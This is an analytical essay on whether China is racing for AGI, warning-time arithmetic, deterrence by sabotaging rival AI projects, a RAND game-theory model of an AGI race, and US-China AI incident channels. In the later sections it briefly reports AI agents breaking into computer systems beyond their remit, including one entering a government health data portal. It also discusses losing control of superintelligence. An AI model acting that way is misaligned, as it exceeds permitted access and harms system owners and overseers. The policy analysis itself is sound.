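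Chinese officials and scholars have mostly described foreign AI programmes by contrasting them with China's own. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition", according to ChinaTalk. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* summarises a panel, including a speaker from a Nankai University institute, that broadly agreed China was not treating AI as a race centred on AGI, computing power or ever larger models. These remarks imply that someone else is racing. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory head who had once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in People's Daily that the technology was moving from weak AI to strong AI and was a "commanding height" in competition between great powers.

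Public remarks are a weak guide to what Chinese intelligence believes, because Beijing has a diplomatic interest in appearing calm. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever the technology can really do, so Beijing's private view would matter a great deal. If Chinese leaders mistook the race among American companies for a secret state project, they might start one of their own or consider sabotage.

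### What Washington says about China

US intelligence agencies said in their 2025 threat assessment that China sought to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030, according to Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*. Their March 2026 annual assessment kept the 2030 date, called China "the most capable competitor" in AI, and said it was driving the adoption of AI at scale at home and abroad (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). Its chapter on AI does not mention AGI.

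China's State Council publicly set the 2030 target of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation in a 2017 plan, five years before ChatGPT appeared. The agencies' statement is therefore accurate but provides almost no information about a recent decision. An unclassified document may also leave out what the agencies know from secret sources.

Congress has asked the question more directly in Section 1535 of the defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025. It orders the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to assess the paths that adversaries may take in AI, including "any pursuit or development" of AGI, and to prepare policy for American systems that approach or reach it. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The Pentagon must send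 Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

The law does not define AGI, so the committee could reach either answer depending on the definition it chose. Basumallik and colleagues also note that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget and required it to meet only quarterly. By the end of June 2026, three months after the deadline for setting it up, no public document showed whether the committee existed. The Pentagon did not have to announce it. Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing on the plans in March.

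### Racing or spreading?

Those who believe that China is racing can point to its companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that "our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI his company's ultimate goal. In early 2025 Alibaba promised to invest about $52 billion in computing over three years, more than it had invested in the previous decade. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have announced AGI initiatives, and Xi met Liang soon after DeepSeek's success. American companies often argue that China is racing, and some of them benefit from that argument. OpenAI has told the US government that China is determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

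ChinaTalk nevertheless judged that the sceptic had the better case, especially about the government. The Bank of China's plan to provide a trillion yuan over five years comes to about $28 billion a year, and it covers robots, new materials and biological manufacturing as well as AI models. The industry ministry did fund "AGI" projects, but it grouped them with the metaverse and asked for data centres with only 1,024 chips by 2025. China added perhaps a million AI chips in 2024, but they were scattered across many small, underused sites. ChinaTalk found no sign of the "whole nation" mobilisation that China once used to build its bombs and first satellite.

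Later writers mostly agree. Brookings describes Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, worldwide adoption and the use of AI in cars, phones and robots. DW reports that the government's "AI Plus" plan aims to embed AI in industry, services, health care and administration. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his co-author Selina Xu, who argue that AGI has distracted American companies while China gives priority to near-term uses. An interview published by the Harvard Kennedy School goes further and calls the spread of AI through the economy the real goal of the contest.

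Official plans for wide adoption of AI are only moderate evidence against a race, because a government that was secretly racing would publish them too. What Beijing does with scarce chips is more informative. Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Yet when Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, Beijing restricted imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would hardly have done that. Beijing could still be preparing for a longer race, in which depending on an American supplier would be a weakness.

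Horinger is weaker evidence of intention. In November 2026 Epoch estimated that it had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Its projected capacity in 2028 is about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. But American export controls would keep Chinese sites small whatever Beijing wanted. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* claims that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three. If that is right, an analyst who judged China's AI programme by the size of its data centres would underrate it.

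The adoption camp is therefore probably right that Beijing had not decided to sprint for AGI, and the best evidence is China's limits on importing foreign chips. Both camps may still be partly right, since founders such as Liang want AGI while ministries want useful robots. A Chinese decision might also depend on events, as Argentina's did in 1982, in which case analysts should state the condition in their estimate. The most likely condition is that China's leaders come to believe that AGI is near and that the United States will reach it first. People's Daily might then start to describe *tongyong rengong zhineng* as matching human intelligence, the government might lift its limits on foreign chips, and competing laboratories might start to train their models on the same machines.

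## How much warning there would be

A correct estimate that a rival was racing for AGI would be of little use if it arrived too late to act on. Even if Britain had learned of Argentina's 1982 order to invade the Falklands on the day the junta gave it, ships sent at once would have arrived about two weeks after the landing. The timing is harder to predict for AGI because nobody has built it or knows how long a state would need.

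### The calculation

Warning time starts only when a government believes that its rival has decided, and some of it goes on the response. What remains is the useful warning:

Useful warning = time to capability − detection time − response time

Time to capability is how long the rival needs, after deciding to race, to build AI that could do serious harm, for instance by giving the rival a decisive military advantage. Detection time includes finding the evidence and persuading leaders to believe it. Response time is how long the chosen response takes to have an effect.

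Suppose that the rival needs 24 months, that detection takes 9 and that the response takes 12:

24 − 9 − 12 = 3 months

The government has 15 months of warning but only three in which to debate the evidence and consult its allies. If the rival needed 18 months, the response would come three months too late, and if it needed 30, the response would be ready nine months early. A 25% error in the guess about how long the rival needs therefore determines whether the warning is useful. Nine months for detection is also optimistic, judging by most of the secret weapons programmes described earlier. Flyorov inferred the American atomic bomb project within six months, but outsiders took five years to learn of Iraq's crash effort.

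### Present-day figures

Large data centres take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to build, according to the Epoch AI figures in the last section. Training and testing a model would add to that, and a reasonable assumption is six months. A state that had to build its data centres first would therefore need between about 19 and 49 months, but one that could take over its companies' data centres might need only six.

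AI could also speed up the research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that if AI systems did all the research on their own and made it only ten times faster, they could fit a decade of progress into a year. If the 24 months in the example were half construction and half research, a tenfold speed-up of the research would cut the total to about 13 months.

The table assumes nine months for detection throughout. A negative figure means that the capability arrives before the response takes effect.

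| Case | Time to capability | Useful warning if the response takes 12 months | Useful warning if it takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first example | 24 months | 3 | 14 |
| New data centre, slowest construction | 49 | 28 | 39 |
| New data centre, fastest construction | 19 | −2 | 9 |
| The first example, with research ten times faster | 13 | −8 | 3 |
| Existing data centres | 6 | −15 | −4 |

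The amount of warning depends most on the rival's time to capability, which varies by 43 months in the table, mainly according to whether the rival has to build anything first. If the data centres already exist, even a spy who reported the decision on the day it was made could not give enough notice for a twelve-month response. The rival largely controls its time to capability, while a threatened government has the most control over its own response time. Preparing the response in advance gains eleven months in the table, compared with nine for perfect detection.

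A government with a year's lead over its rival can discover a race late and still be ahead. The Asia Society claims that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. If so, most of that margin has gone. But such comparisons depend on models that outsiders can test, and companies sometimes hold back their best ones, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Mythos, a model skilled at breaking into computer systems, so the true gap may be wider or narrower than the published one.

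The largest data centres would also keep growing during the 21 months that detection and response take in the example. Epoch found that the record computing capacity of a single data centre doubles every seven months, so the largest site would grow eightfold in that time. A government that planned its response around the scale it first saw would prepare for a much smaller project than the one it would face.

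### DeepSeek, January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI had released a preview of its first model of this type only four months earlier. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes R1 as far cheaper than the leading American models and less dependent on large infrastructure. DeepSeek attributed this partly to better algorithms. The release shocked financial markets and the technology industry.

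The commentary quotes the Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which reported that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised" and inferred that the intelligence agencies had not warned them. That inference is weak, since officials do not always read or believe what their agencies send them, as the Korean War showed. The evidence was also public, as DeepSeek had published a detailed report in December 2024 on the model from which it developed R1.

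DeepSeek's R1 is a good example of a surprise about capability, because an analyst watching for giant data centres would have had little reason to expect it. It is not an example of a missed race decision, because DeepSeek is a company and announced its result publicly. A state that wanted to keep a lead would have kept the result secret, and foreign governments might then have learned of it much later.

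### Deterrence by sabotage

"Superintelligence Strategy" is a paper by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. It argues that a state would feel threatened if a rival were about to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If the rival kept control of the system, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect states to sabotage any project that came close, and they expect the prospect of sabotage to deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes relations between the AI powers.

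They set out a ladder of responses:

1. Spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

The proposal is a way to cut response time from a year to weeks, and it could also lengthen the time a rival needs to reach the capability. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that no state can defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that burying one takes three to five times as long as ordinary construction. Even at the fastest ordinary pace, a buried data centre would take more than three years to build, and the builder's rivals would have all that time to sabotage the site before it opened.

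*Superintelligence Strategy* opposes an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. It argues that satellites could easily observe a compound in the desert, that China would not sit idle while the United States finished it, and that the typical result would be extreme escalation.

The plan recommends cyberattacks partly because training runs often fail on their own, which would hide the attacker's role. This secrecy undermines deterrence, because a state that blames its failed training run on bad luck has not learned that racing brings punishment. Covert sabotage might delay a project, but a rival has to know about a threat to be deterred by it.

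### Can the projects be observed?

Sabotage can deter a race only if the other side would notice the race. The AI Frontiers commentary accepts the basic idea but doubts that the other side would notice, for four reasons. Chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress because better algorithms can substitute for them, as DeepSeek showed. Progress may come in bursts that are over before anyone has checked the evidence. Research takes place in many laboratories, some spread over several sites. Finally, the spying needed to follow all this would itself raise tensions, since an agent who can measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

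*Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers these points. It relies on espionage as well as satellites, and claims that a hidden flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. It also wants rival states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody has to rely on espionage alone. Eventually, it suggests, AI systems could inspect a site and report only whether it was breaking the rules, without revealing its secrets. The commentator replies that such inspectors do not yet exist and may come too late.

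The critics have the better case on speed. If superintelligence could emerge within days, as some theorists think possible, neither spies nor inspectors could help much once the process had started. Their point about scattered laboratories is weaker, because a government in a hurry would want to concentrate its chips and its best researchers. Spying on people could also reveal what satellites cannot, including the decision to race. But the commentator thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to penetrate than American ones, so Beijing might detect an American race where Washington would miss a Chinese one.

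Deterrence can work even if some races go undetected, because a leader who thinks there is an even chance of discovery may still hold back. False alarms weaken it much more, since states gain little by showing restraint if rivals may attack them anyway.

### The race as a game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models why two governments might race even if both would prefer not to. Each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. The country that develops AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents catastrophes such as losing control of the system. A country that holds back while the other accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of developing AGI first.

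If the rival holds back, accelerating brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) at a cost of c. Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25:

(0.5 − 0.25) × (100 − 20) = 20

If c is below 20, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does and both end up worse off than if they had held back. If c is above 20, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate always does better by accelerating too.

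The RAND researchers assume that both sides have the same information, and they list this among the model's limitations. Relaxing the assumption shows why intelligence matters. Suppose that c is 30, so that restraint is possible, and that a government puts the chance that its rival is accelerating at q. It will accelerate if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > (1 − q) × c, or 20 > (1 − q) × 30, so q > 1/3

In the last section's invented figures, a forced merger of laboratories raised the estimated chance of a race from 10 to 69 per cent. In this example, the merger would be enough to start a race even if the government that ordered it had some other purpose.

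Abraham and her colleagues also study a version with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round. Restraint can last in this version if each country threatens to accelerate for good once the other does. The threat works only if countries can detect cheating, and any delay in detection makes cheating more attractive. If the chance of AGI arriving were 3 per cent a month, a country that raced undetected for nine months would have about a 24 per cent chance of AGI arriving before its rival reacted.

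### The price of a false alarm

The commentary in AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical false alarm in which China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, Washington concludes that China is racing for superintelligence, and American sabotage leads to retaliation. The commentator also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first.

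In the last section's example, if a government attacked whenever it saw a record-breaking data centre, about 87 per cent of its targets would not be part of a race. If it waited for a forced merger, 31 per cent of its targets would still not be part of one.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm on each side. Suppose that letting a real race succeed would do harm of 100, and that an attack, with the retaliation it provoked, would do harm of 40 whether or not there had been a race. Suppose too that an attack would always end the race. The government should then attack only if it puts the chance of a race above 40 per cent:

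40 / 100 = 0.40

Leaders who thought that losing the race would mean the end of their state might put the first harm at 1,000. The threshold would then fall to 4 per cent, below the starting figure of 10 per cent in the last section, so these leaders would attack before seeing any evidence. Describing superintelligence as a threat to national survival, as supporters and critics of sabotage both do, pushes governments towards this conclusion.

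The calculation also overstates the case for attack. Sabotage might only delay a project, and it might persuade a state that was not racing to begin, as Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor did in Iraq, according to Iraqi officials. American leaders seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and his co-authors mention, but let it go ahead. China's first test in 1964 did not lead to the catastrophe that an advocate of attack might have predicted.

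Spying, the mildest response to an alarm, does much less damage than stronger responses if the alarm is false, and it may show whether the alarm is true. If discovered, though, the intrusion could look like the start of sabotage.

### What governments have set up

China and the United States began high-level talks on the dangers of AI under President Biden. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland where the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that China naturally regards any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two governments nevertheless agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest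 in further talks until the arrival of Mythos in the spring of 2026 alarmed both governments.

On 20 September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the two sides proposed notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Five days later, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

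According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

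Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, when they were due to settle the details, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The next day Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

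The channel could reduce false alarms about sabotage. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, breaking into computers in the other country (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). One of OpenAI's agents had already got into a government health data portal in Australia. If an American agent got into a Chinese laboratory by accident, Chinese officials could easily take it for covert sabotage, and a prompt explanation might stop them from retaliating. Triolo thinks both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold and assign technical staff.

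The channel would do much less to reveal a race. A government would deny racing whether or not it was true, so a denial, like the Soviet assurances about Cuba in 1962, should hardly change an analyst's estimate. The published terms do not mention inspecting data centres or counting chips, whose results would be harder to fake. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

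Washington has done more to lengthen the time China would need to build AGI. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as it tried to develop its own, and was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, a Chinese race would take longer and give more warning. But the restrictions also give Beijing a reason to build a chip industry that American officials could not slow and whose output they could not easily count.

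Some American measures could cause a false alarm in Beijing. In the same week, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. A Chinese analyst might take this as a sign that Washington was gathering computing power for a national project, although Trump presented it as a way to keep construction at home.

On 3 December the White House also announced that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of the year and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls should keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which would mean fewer incidents for a foreign government to misread. If the auditors published their findings, Chinese analysts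 would also have better evidence about what the American laboratories were doing, but the announcement did not commit them to publish anything.
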